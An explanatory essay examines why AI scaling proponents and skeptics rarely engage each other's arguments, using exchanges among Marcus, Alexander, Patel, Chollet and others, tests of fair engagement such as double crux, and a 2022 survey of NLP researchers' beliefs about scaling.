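# Why AI skeptics and proponents of scaling rarely engage each other, and what a rigorous exchange would have to settle

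## The two camps and the claims they dispute

In the debate over scaling, AI researchers, forecasters and critics disagree about how far today's methods of building AI can go. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train very large statistical models on very large collections of data. Their systems have improved year after year as the companies increased the size of the models, the quantity of data and the amount of calculation used (compute). Proponents of scaling expect these methods, with more compute and data and ordinary refinements, to reach or come close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as an AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Skeptics expect the same methods to stop well short of that. If the proponents are right, AGI may be near, and its arrival depends mainly on money, chips and electricity. The date is much harder to estimate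 if the skeptics are right, because AGI would then depend on ideas outside the mainstream of current practice.

### How developers train and use a language model

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model on text from websites, books and computer code, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make each token that actually comes next more probable. The usual measure of prediction error is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The error on a single token is 0.69 if the model assigned it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability was 0.9.

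Such a model picks up grammar, arithmetic and French during pretraining to the extent that they help it predict text; nobody programs them in. The pretrained model is good at continuing a document but often poor at carrying out a request, so developers add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Software tests can score coding attempts and an answer key can score mathematics, so the model can practice on an enormous scale without a human judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in those two fields. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to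 confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Developers can also use more compute while the model answers. The model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer, or it produces many candidate answers and a selection procedure picks one. The parameters stay fixed. "More compute" can therefore mean a larger pretraining run, more reinforcement learning or more calculation per question, and evidence that one of these improves performance does not automatically apply to the other two.

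Most people now use a model through another layer of ordinary software, called the harness. *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, compares the bare model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass slips of paper under the door. The harness is the program outside that reads each slip, carries out the errand and decides what information goes back in. Together, the model and harness make an agent. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of Claude Code, its programming assistant. It had more than 500,000 lines, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. The product therefore includes much more than a model, though the line count does not measure how much of the agent's ability comes from the harness.

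Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring. One that comes up constantly in this debate is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR draws on three collections of tasks, which cover research engineering in machine learning, a wider range of software engineering, and small operations on a computer. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, often 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

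### Four meanings of "scaling works"

People who argue about whether scaling works may have any of four claims in mind:

- (a) Prediction error keeps falling as developers add compute, data and parameters. Researchers have fitted formulas to this relation, the so-called scaling laws.
- (b) Useful abilities, such as writing working code or answering questions in medicine, keep rising too.
- (c) Today's methods, with ordinary refinements, suffice for general intelligence.
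- (d) They suffice with resources that someone could actually supply soon.

Each claim in the list is stronger than the one before it and needs its own evidence. A lower average error on text does not show which abilities have improved. Abilities might improve for a long time and still level off below the human range. Methods that would suffice in principle might need more chips, power or data than anyone can provide in the next decade, in which case (c) would be true and (d) false.

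An exchange from 2022 shows that a person can consistently accept the first two claims and reject the third. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had predicted that the many flaws of the image generator DALL-E would soon disappear. As evidence, he noted that later versions of OpenAI's language models had fixed most of the errors that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had compiled for the early ones. In a reply that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was "genuinely better than GPT-2" and that the probability of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away.

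That position is coherent. If a model answers by recombining patterns in its training data, its score on any published list of questions should rise as developers add data, but it should still fail on questions that differ enough from anything in the data. A list of repaired errors supports (b) without settling (c). However, unless the skeptic says in advance which failures will persist after more scaling, no run of successes can count against the position.

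### The proponents

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, summarized the proponents' view on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026. According to Infobae, he returned to a hypothesis he had formed in 2017, that ingenuity and new methods do not matter very much, and that computing power, data and the amount of training matter more. This supports (c). The hypothesis concerns which inputs drive progress, and it leaves room for a good deal of engineering as long as that engineering helps put compute and data to use.

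Alexander takes a different view in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, his autumn 2026 reply to the psychologist. He proposes that AI intelligence depends on parameter count and training data much as animal intelligence depends on the number of neurons, but he calls this a speculative research program and does not ask Pinker to accept it. He relies on the more modest argument that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 in every way, that developers will use the same process to build the next several generations, and that although improvement will level off eventually, there is "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", including just below human level. He grants that current systems are better than people at some things and worse at others, but expects continued improvement to carry them past people even where they are relatively weak.

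The evidence he cites for (b) is strong. For example, he says Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI systems' scores across very different benchmarks, so the gains come across many tests at once. His step to (c) rests instead on the fact that nobody has shown where the ceiling is. A skeptic can accept that without inferring that the ceiling is above human level.

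Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. His camp goes furthest toward (d) because it gives dates. In November 2026 the group shortened its timelines again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with the group, though much less than any skeptic does. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he discusses the change and puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

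Amodei's remark leaves out another route that a forecast of this type can take. Systems of today's design might lack something that general intelligence requires but become good enough at AI research to discover it. So someone who says that AGI needs a new idea and someone who expects an AI to have that idea in 2027 do not yet contradict each other. They disagree about whether current methods can produce a capable researcher, which is a narrower question than (c) and easier to test.

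### The skeptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, now calls large language models a dead end. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to build "world models" at a startup called AMI. These systems learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because by the age of four a child has taken in as much raw data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from text. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese site DoNews, relays the arithmetic he likes to use. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and the text publicly available on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion. At three bytes per token, that text is about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been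 awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 2 megabytes per second, which also makes about 100 terabytes.

The sums are right as orders of magnitude, but they compare only the volume of data. Much of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, and the figures do not show that intelligence needs the rest. The conclusion is also narrower than (c), since developers already train models on images, sound and the outcomes of the models' own actions. A proponent could accept every number and treat video as one more kind of data to scale. LeCun's case against (c) therefore depends on his further view that language models are the wrong kind of system for learning about the physical world.

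Marcus, now an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in a 2026 stage interview (summarized in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*) that pure language models will not reach AGI unless developers combine them with symbolic AI, the older tradition in which programmers write explicit rules and operations on symbols. This combination is called neurosymbolic AI. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) oppose the "scaling is all you need" hypothesis, arguing that large models still struggle with reliable symbolic reasoning.

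Marcus also told an interviewer in November 2026 that companies have been wrapping their models in conventional programming since late 2023. He said no one merely enlarges language models any more, although the companies let the public think otherwise. He considers the harness around Claude Code symbolic AI, and therefore a vindication of his view. A proponent can regard the same half-million lines of code as an ordinary refinement of the kind (c) has always allowed. They agree on the facts about the code but disagree about where "today's methods" end. Unless they settle that first, both could claim to have been right if an agent reached general intelligence tomorrow.

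François Chollet is the clearest example of someone who accepts (b) and denies (c). He created the ARC-AGI benchmark to test whether a system can pick up new skills outside its training data. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet describes a 2024 podcast interview in which Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI but accepted that they could still become more powerful, more autonomous and more useful to businesses. He thought OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, because money for language models crowded out other approaches. The interview took place before models that reason at length before answering were widely used, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks of the systems of late 2026.

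Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, does not fit neatly into either camp. Proponents of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that exploit growing compute have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Yet in a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that language models are the wrong approach because they learn to imitate what people write, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn from the consequences of its own actions and keep learning while it operates.

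These four skeptics disagree with one another. When Marcus published an article in 2022 under the title "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", LeCun was among those who ridiculed it; a commentary in Fortune (2025) recalls his retort that AI was not hitting a wall and that cars with AI-powered driving assistance were not hitting walls either. Their remedies also conflict. Marcus, in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, wants AI to learn from how humans reason and represent concepts, and calls for cognitive scientists to help. Sutton's essay warns against that strategy. A proponent who refutes the argument from the poverty of text has therefore not answered the argument from unreliable symbolic reasoning. Skeptics cannot treat their arguments as strengthening one another, because not all of their diagnoses can be right.

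### Skepticism about danger and about economic effects

"AI skepticism" often refers to doubts about whether AI is dangerous or will be profitable, as well as doubts about scaling. LeCun told Fortune in October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. That is a view about what advanced AI would do, and it could be right or wrong regardless of whether he is right about language models. Pinker's quarrel with Alexander likewise began over danger and moved to whether AI will keep improving.

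Marcus has an economic thesis as well as a technical one. Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’* reports that he warns about OpenAI's valuation and the rising cost of financing data centers, and that he cites a Bank of England study of some 10,000 decision-makers that found limited productivity gains so far. All of this could be true even if (c) is also true, just as many railway companies went bankrupt although the railways worked. A profitable AI industry would also not show that its methods lead to general intelligence.

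*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the fullest academic account of the disagreement, uses this other axis, dividing the field by whether people expect AGI to transform society. "Transformationalists" think continued AI development will inevitably have a profound effect, while "skeptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, treat the transformation as certain. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, treat it as likely provided that current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the rate or the model; the forecaster Theodore Modis, for instance, expects growth to flatten where Kurzweil expects it to keep accelerating. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher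 Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

Fisher and Severini trace the split to three questions. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could people recognize it if it did? Over what timescale do predictions about technology make sense? Will innovation accelerate exponentially, continue at a steady pace or stagnate? They hold that none of the answers can be proved scientifically and that the debate is fundamentally philosophical.

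Their division does not match the one over scaling. The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, an early strong transformationalist on their map, wrote in 1983 that the technical process leading to superhuman intelligence could not yet be predicted and was "not important", so his view did not depend on (c). The economist Daron Acemoglu appears among their skeptics mainly for his low estimate of AI's effect on productivity over ten years, but one of his reasons does bear on a ceiling. He argues that where there is no good information on the desired outcome, AI will learn mostly from what humans do in similar situations and so will not outperform them. This is close to the limit of reinforcement learning on tasks that no program can score.

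The thesis that the dispute is philosophical is more convincing for the transformation of society than for scaling. Fisher and Severini themselves treat whether current technologies can keep scaling up as a technical question, on which the public has reason to defer to experts. Claims (a) and (b) can be tested by measurement, and people on both sides have changed their minds about (b) because of results.

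### Capabilities in late 2026

On tasks with a checkable answer, AI systems were improving fast at the end of 2026, with no clear sign of a slowdown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's earlier chart had shown the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubling about every four months. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and according to Newsroom America, some capabilities kept improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

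Companies' internal figures show the same unevenness. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring a training run and 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own product, and it describes humans as still central to the work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calls current capabilities impressive but argues that the company's data count against the fast forecasts. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents can handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.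 He disputes the speed of (b) on messy work, and a person could agree with him while accepting (c).

METR reviewed Anthropic from August to October and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research, though this estimate is very uncertain, and is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the speed-up. METR warned that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real gain. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR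 found most informative. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the following twelve months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review.

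## What it means to engage an opposing argument

Skeptics and proponents of scaling quote, answer and mock one another in public, yet people in both camps complain that the other ignores their arguments. The complaint can be fair even when there are many replies, because a reply may not address the argument it responds to. To engage an opposing argument, a critic must restate it in a form that the opponent accepts, and then attack a premise that the argument needs. Each side must also say what would change its mind.

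### Three tests of engagement

In a 2011 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check whether people understand their opponents as well as they claim. He was responding to a fellow economist, Paul Krugman, who had claimed that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives cannot explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join a chat room with five liberals who hold doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan called this the ideological Turing test, after the test that a machine passes if a judge cannot reliably tell it from a human in conversation. The judges must hold the view being explained, since a caricature may well convince someone who already rejects it.

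Ilya Somin, a libertarian legal scholar, once tried to argue as a liberal. He reports in *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded, partly because they knew his real views and were on their guard. Public debates about AI have the same problem, since audiences already know which side Gary Marcus is on. The nearest practical substitute for a blind test is to ask the opponent whether the restatement of their view is fair.

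Steelmanning is a looser practice. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus describes it as taking the strongest version of an argument you can find and trying to refute it. A steelman can be better than anything the opponent has said, but it can also differ from what the opponent believes. If someone rebuilt LeCun's case against language models around the price of electricity, the argument might be good, but LeCun could fairly say it wasn't his.

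Restating an opposing argument fairly does little good if the reply then attacks a claim the conclusion doesn't depend on. Suppose a skeptic argues that language models cannot reach general intelligence because they learn only from text, and mentions in passing that the models also invent legal citations. Eliminating the invented citations would fix a real fault but leave the argument unanswered, while showing that models can learn from video would challenge a premise the conclusion depends on. To find such premises, a critic has to write out the argument and check whether the conclusion would still follow without each one.

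The last test comes from double crux, a method for handling disagreements taught by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. A statement is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) proposes that two people who disagree look for a crux that they share and also disagree about. For example, a proponent might give up on scaling if much larger models still could not follow the plot of a novel, while a skeptic might accept scaling if they could. The two would then have something to test. The search often fails because the cruxes do not overlap, and evidence that would change one person's mind would not change the other's. CFAR's introduction to the method compares it to a folk recipe, and the handbook version, Sabien's *Double Crux*, is labeled "preliminary/tentative".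 The method is best regarded as a useful habit rather than a finished procedure.

These tests are separate from contact, civility and agreement. LeCun made contact when he answered Marcus's article about a wall with a joke about cars, but the joke did not address any premise. A rude reply can refute the premise that an entire argument depends on, even if an hour of friendly conversation would have avoided it. Two people can pass all three tests and still disagree because they weigh the same evidence differently. Caplan argued that if someone can explain a position correctly and still rejects it, the position is less likely to be correct, though he admitted that this criterion is imperfect.

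### Alexander and Marcus in 2022

The exchange began in January 2020, when Marcus published a list of prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 had completed badly. When one prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, the model gave the total as five. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. In one of their stories, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead."

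In *My Bet* (June 2022), Alexander ran fifteen of the failed prompts through a newer version of GPT-3. It got five to seven of the nine GPT-2 failures right, depending on how strict the marking is, and he gave it four and a half out of six on the GPT-3 list. He saw a recurring cycle in which a critic finds a task that supposedly requires true intelligence, a bigger pattern-matcher performs it a year or two later, and the critics move on to a slightly harder task. He stressed that this did not prove Marcus wrong, since programmers could have kept repairing ELIZA, a primitive early chatbot, without giving it anything like human intelligence.

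In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that particular answers had improved but objected to the sample. Alexander had retested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could see whether those answers had improved but not whether others had got worse. When Davis ran the full set of questions from his and Marcus's GPT-3 article, the gain was much smaller and some answers had become worse. The objection is sound, because even a model that answered at random would seem to improve if the tester repeated only the questions it had failed.

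Marcus cared more about what the mistakes reveal. Written out, his argument has four premises:

- Language models make mistakes that a system with a working model of the world would not make.
- They therefore lack such a model.
- More text makes them better at matching patterns but does not supply one.
- General intelligence requires one.

Alexander's retest measured only how often the mistakes occur. In his second post, he disputed that the mistakes show a missing faculty. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%. He then asked whether the child had a model of the world. He also cited interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria conducted with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and asked what color they are in a place that always has snow. The man answered that he had seen only black bears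 and did not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander suggested that people build logical reasoning out of something like predictive pattern-matching, and that a large enough network might do so too.

If Alexander is right, the claim that more data cannot supply a world model also fails. One child and a few interviews are far too little to establish his theory, and he put himself close to 50-50 on it. Marcus replied that an AGI should improve on people where people are flawed, so copying human errors is the wrong standard. But Alexander had cited human errors to show that a mistake does not prove a faculty is missing, and Marcus did not address that. Marcus did offer evidence for his third premise, citing BIG-bench, a study of language models with 442 authors, which found that performance improved with scale on some measures and not on others.

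Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, also accused Alexander of attacking a straw man. He quoted Alexander as writing that Marcus took GPT's failures to "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end, whereas Marcus had called them evidence. He further complained that Alexander made him look like a lone crusader, although many researchers shared his doubts. The charge about proof was fair. Alexander apparently corrected the passage, which now reads "provide evidence", but a later one still describes Marcus as inferring that a ridiculous mistake "proves" a lack of common sense. The correction matters because a few counterexamples would refute a claim of proof but not necessarily an argument from evidence.

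Marcus and Alexander both partly specified what would change their minds. Marcus first offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander expected them to succeed, so the bet would not have tested their disagreement. Alexander then gave a 40% chance that AGI will arrive without any further paradigm shift, and a 66% chance that it will descend from deep learning without anyone deliberately adding the kind of symbolic systems Marcus favors. Marcus gave a 90% chance that a shift is needed and an 80% chance that it will involve symbols. He took the remaining 34% to be Alexander's estimate for the symbolic route. But 10 percentage points of that were for AGI that does not descend from deep learning at all, which leaves 24% for deep learning with added symbols. The gap between the two men may therefore be wider than Marcus thought.

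The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Marcus to name tasks at which a far larger model, a "GPT-10", would still do poorly without new ideas. Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if such a model, changed only in size, could take in whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. Alexander made no matching promise, but he gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. Marcus's condition is clear but may never apply, because developers no longer change only the size of their models.

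GPT-4 later answered all fifteen of the original prompts correctly, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained it on the published questions, but another had reworded a couple of them and got equally good answers. The result shows that language models can answer those particular questions, but it does not settle Marcus's claim about whole classes of problem, such as physical, social and practical reasoning. Another commenter observed that if some class of problems stays hard for these models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that they keep struggling with.

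Pinker instead took the lists of failures as tests of whether human language works the way GPT-3 does, and noted that a machine can match a natural ability by other means, as an airplane does with flight. On this reading, the failures may be good evidence about the human mind but weaker evidence about how far the technology can go.

The argument resumed in July 2025, when Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that an image generator had drawn all five scenes specified in a 2022 bet with a reader. Marcus accepted the win but denied that it showed mastery of compositionality, the ability to build a whole from specified parts. He produced new failures, including a bear drawn with two heads instead of three. Alexander had described a similar failure in his own post and attributed it to something like limited working memory, an explanation Marcus did not discuss. Alexander replied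 in *Open Thread 390* that he had already covered every objection except the possibility that the generator had been trained on the old prompts. He added that it also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty. Neither disputed the other's pictures, but they disagreed about whether the remaining failures reflect a limitation that will shrink or a missing ability.

### Patel's "Will scaling work?"

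Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) presents the dispute as a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. Skeptic first argues that training an AI to write a scientific paper would take, on a rough extrapolation, about 10^35 arithmetic operations and 100,000 times more text than is available. Believer answers that models can generate their own training material. If a model completes a hard task once in a hundred attempts, reinforcement learning can raise the rate to ten in a hundred and then ninety. This only requires models to be better at judging reasoning than at producing it.

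That reply disputes a premise Skeptic needs, that the shortage has no remedy. Skeptic responds that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has, and that nobody has shown it can add new ones. Believer does not answer this, and the next speech is about benchmark scores, which had risen consistently while compute grew by eight orders of magnitude.

Skeptic objects that many benchmark questions test memory, such as one asking who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born. On SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software, GPT-4 had solved only 1.7% of the tasks at the time. Believer argues that predicting text well requires understanding its subject, since nobody can continue a passage of evolutionary biology without grasping the theory. Skeptic replies that the training procedure did the compressing, and that this does not show the model can discover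 anything itself. Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and merely absorbing the theory does not make a person more intelligent. Believer then says that engineers built steam engines long before anyone understood thermodynamics, and that one can just look at the line on the chart. This evades Skeptic's question of whether the line measures progress toward generality.

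Speaking for himself, Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, will lead to AGI by 2040. He also wrote that the approach looks doomed if synthetic data and self-play do not work. Few proponents have stated a condition so plainly. Developers' later gains from reinforcement learning in coding and mathematics count in Believer's favor, although in those fields a program can check the answers.

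The dialogue cannot pass the test of restatement on its own, because an invented skeptic never rejects a paraphrase. Patel gave Skeptic some strong arguments. For example, Skeptic says that a child who learns that the sun is at the center of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, whereas a model has to be trained on an idea many times in many contexts. But Skeptic's case depends mainly on scarce data and inefficient learning, so a reader could agree with Believer throughout without having seen an answer to Marcus's arguments.

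### Patel's interview with Chollet

In June 2024 Patel interviewed François Chollet, a real skeptic, who argued that language models store patterns from their training data and blend them, and that common benchmarks reward this. Chollet defines general intelligence as the ability to master any unfamiliar skill quickly from very little data. Patel asked why a system with enough stored skills would not be intelligent for all practical purposes. Chollet conceded that it might be if the world never changed, but said that the world keeps producing situations nobody could have trained for.

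So Chollet's argument depends on a premise about the world as well as one about language models. Patel's best challenge was that Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Chollet replied that a model able to generalize so well should also solve the much simpler puzzles in his ARC benchmark, on which language models were then doing badly. Translating Kalamang looks like more than recall, but a system that generalizes broadly should not fail at puzzles most people find easy.

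Unlike Patel's invented Skeptic, Chollet could immediately correct a restatement of his view. Patel suggested that even on Chollet's account, a model's reasoning would improve as the model grew. Chollet agreed, which confused Patel. Chollet then explained that he was talking about generality, which does not come from adding up skill at many separate tasks. He also allowed that systems relying on memorization could automate many of today's jobs, potentially most of them. Part of the remaining dispute was about wording, as Patel complained that Chollet called the same performance "skill" in a person and "memorization" in a machine.

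Chollet said he would change his mind if a model adapted on the fly to something truly absent from its training data, but that he would want to know how it had achieved its score. Patel cited the leading entry on ARC as evidence that language models could do the task. Its developers had trained a language model on millions of artificial puzzles and then adjusted it further during the test. Chollet thought it succeeded because it kept learning during the test, which an ordinary language model does not do. Patel's published crux, the success of synthetic data, would not have settled this disagreement, because training on more data of any kind would still leave open whether a model can handle what the data omits.

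A reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum praised Patel's interview with Chollet as the kind of good-faith exchange the debate badly needed. The reviewer also thought Chollet had won the argument about memorization, though that verdict carries less weight coming from an avowed skeptic. But the reviewer correctly noted that Patel treated his guests differently. He questioned Chollet hard for an hour but went easy for four hours on Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects transformative AI soon.

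### The forum dispute over AGI by 2030

In April 2025 another skeptic published *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* on the same forum. Besides making technical and economic arguments, the skeptic accused people who predict AGI soon of being insular, intolerant of disagreement and closed to even gentle criticism, and of resembling a subculture more than a scientific community.

The best-informed challenge came from someone who also doubts that language models will scale to AGI. Others in the thread call him Steven, and he is apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He had recently discussed his doubts with a couple of dozen safety researchers at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. He said that practically everyone wanted to hear them, and that he got annoyed at repeating himself. Most had substantive counterarguments ready. However, several newcomers had apparently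 never considered that today's large models might not scale to AGI, and the skeptic who wrote the post took this as proof of insularity.

They were partly arguing about different charges. Ignorance among newcomers suggests that a community is inward-looking, not that it is intolerant. Believers in near-term AGI also ridicule LeCun, and some did so in the thread itself, which gave the skeptic better evidence of hostility. But a few mocking comments and one man's recollection of a single conference are both weak evidence about a whole community.

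The same report shows how restating an opponent's view can go wrong. Most of the researchers argued that today's models will reach AGI with modifications and surrounding software that nobody has invented yet. This is a weaker claim than saying that the models will get there simply by growing, and an argument against pure scaling does not refute it. Steven rejected both claims. He also noticed that people who see a 10% or 20% chance that a different paradigm is needed spend most of their time thinking as though that chance did not exist, and he admitted to a similar habit.

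The skeptic responded fully to one technical objection in the thread but not to another. The skeptic had written that AI progress did not look faster than Moore's law, the trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. A commenter replied that nearly everyone agrees AGI by 2030 would require faster progress than that, so the comparison was not a crux, and the skeptic rewrote the passage. The skeptic also held that AGI needs deep scientific discoveries that could take decades. A commenter answered that AI had come this far with almost none, and asked why that should change. The skeptic called the view normal and recommended LeCun's talks, but did not answer the question in the thread.

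Steven shared the skeptic's main technical belief but disputed a weaker premise that the headline needed. Even if language models never reach AGI, ruling out AGI by 2030 also requires assuming that no other approach could grow from an obscure paper into a heavily funded technology within about five years, and Steven thought one might.

The participants were less clear about what would change their minds. The skeptic said that no score on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's test, would show that a system was an AGI, and that a much better sign of progress would be language models replacing people in several kinds of job for which nobody can write step-by-step instructions. One participant who expected AGI soon promised to admit error if it had not arrived in five years, but added that the most likely reason for a delay would be a worldwide moratorium. A moratorium would leave the technical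 question open.

### How far engagement is absent

The two camps do engage each other to some extent. Alexander, Marcus, Patel and Chollet all identified premises that mattered to the other side, and Marcus and Chollet each named results that would shift their views. But none of the four exchanges produced a proposition that both sides accepted in advance as a crux and defined closely enough to test. Alexander and Marcus came closest when they both gave odds on a paradigm shift, but Marcus said the hard part was deciding what should count as one.

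These cases cannot show how common engagement is, because people are more likely to remember and link to a good exchange than an unproductive one. They also leave out the people with the most relevant knowledge. A blogger and a podcaster made the case for scaling to Marcus and Chollet, and neither works at a company that trains the largest models. Patel wrote that the people who could have produced a better post than his were prevented by confidentiality or had more valuable uses for their time.

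## Why the camps seldom meet

Confidentiality keeps some of the best-informed people out of the debate, but even people who are free to talk rarely agree on a test. Participants and observers blame this on false beliefs about what most researchers think, reliance on different experts, the habit of attributing opponents' views to their motives instead of answering them, and incentives involving money, reputation and audience. Surveys provide some evidence about the first two causes. The evidence about the other two consists mainly of examples, and much of what people say about them is conjecture.

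### False beliefs about support for scaling

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language. In May and June 2022, about five months before the release of ChatGPT, respondents said whether they agreed with each of a series of statements about controversies in the field, then estimated what percentage of their colleagues would agree.

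The survey included a strong claim about scaling, that established techniques, scaled up with compute and data that could exist this century, will be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but on average they had predicted that 47% would. The gap between predicted and actual agreement was wider than for any other question in the survey.

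Guesswork could explain some of it, but not all. Respondents picked one of five ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints, so a group with no idea would also have averaged about 50%. But such a group would have predicted about 50% for the rival views too. About half of the respondents agreed that some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and about half that some will require strong assumptions built in by experts, yet the average predictions for both were below 40%. On whether a model trained only on text could in some sense understand language, the average prediction was 49% and the true figure 51%. So respondents judged their field accurately on one notorious controversy but overestimated its support for scaling and underestimated its support for the alternatives.

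Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of ever-larger models did not reflect opinion in the field. Their survey found a similar pattern with conferences' anonymity rules. Respondents underestimated support for the rules (51% predicted, 63% actual), possibly because critics were so vocal on Twitter. A vocal minority could have had the same effect on beliefs about scaling, though the survey did not test this. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors on average.

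The results cover 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all who had done so. Nearly three quarters were academics, 58% were in the United States, and Twitter was the most common way they had heard of the survey. These biases could change the 17% considerably, but they would have to be enormous to raise it to 47%.

A more serious problem is that the statement doesn't quite match what proponents of scaling believe. It concerns language tasks rather than general intelligence, and the phrase "established existing techniques" leaves little room for refinements. Even Alexander, who that year doubted AGI would arrive without another paradigm shift, might well have ticked "weakly disagree".

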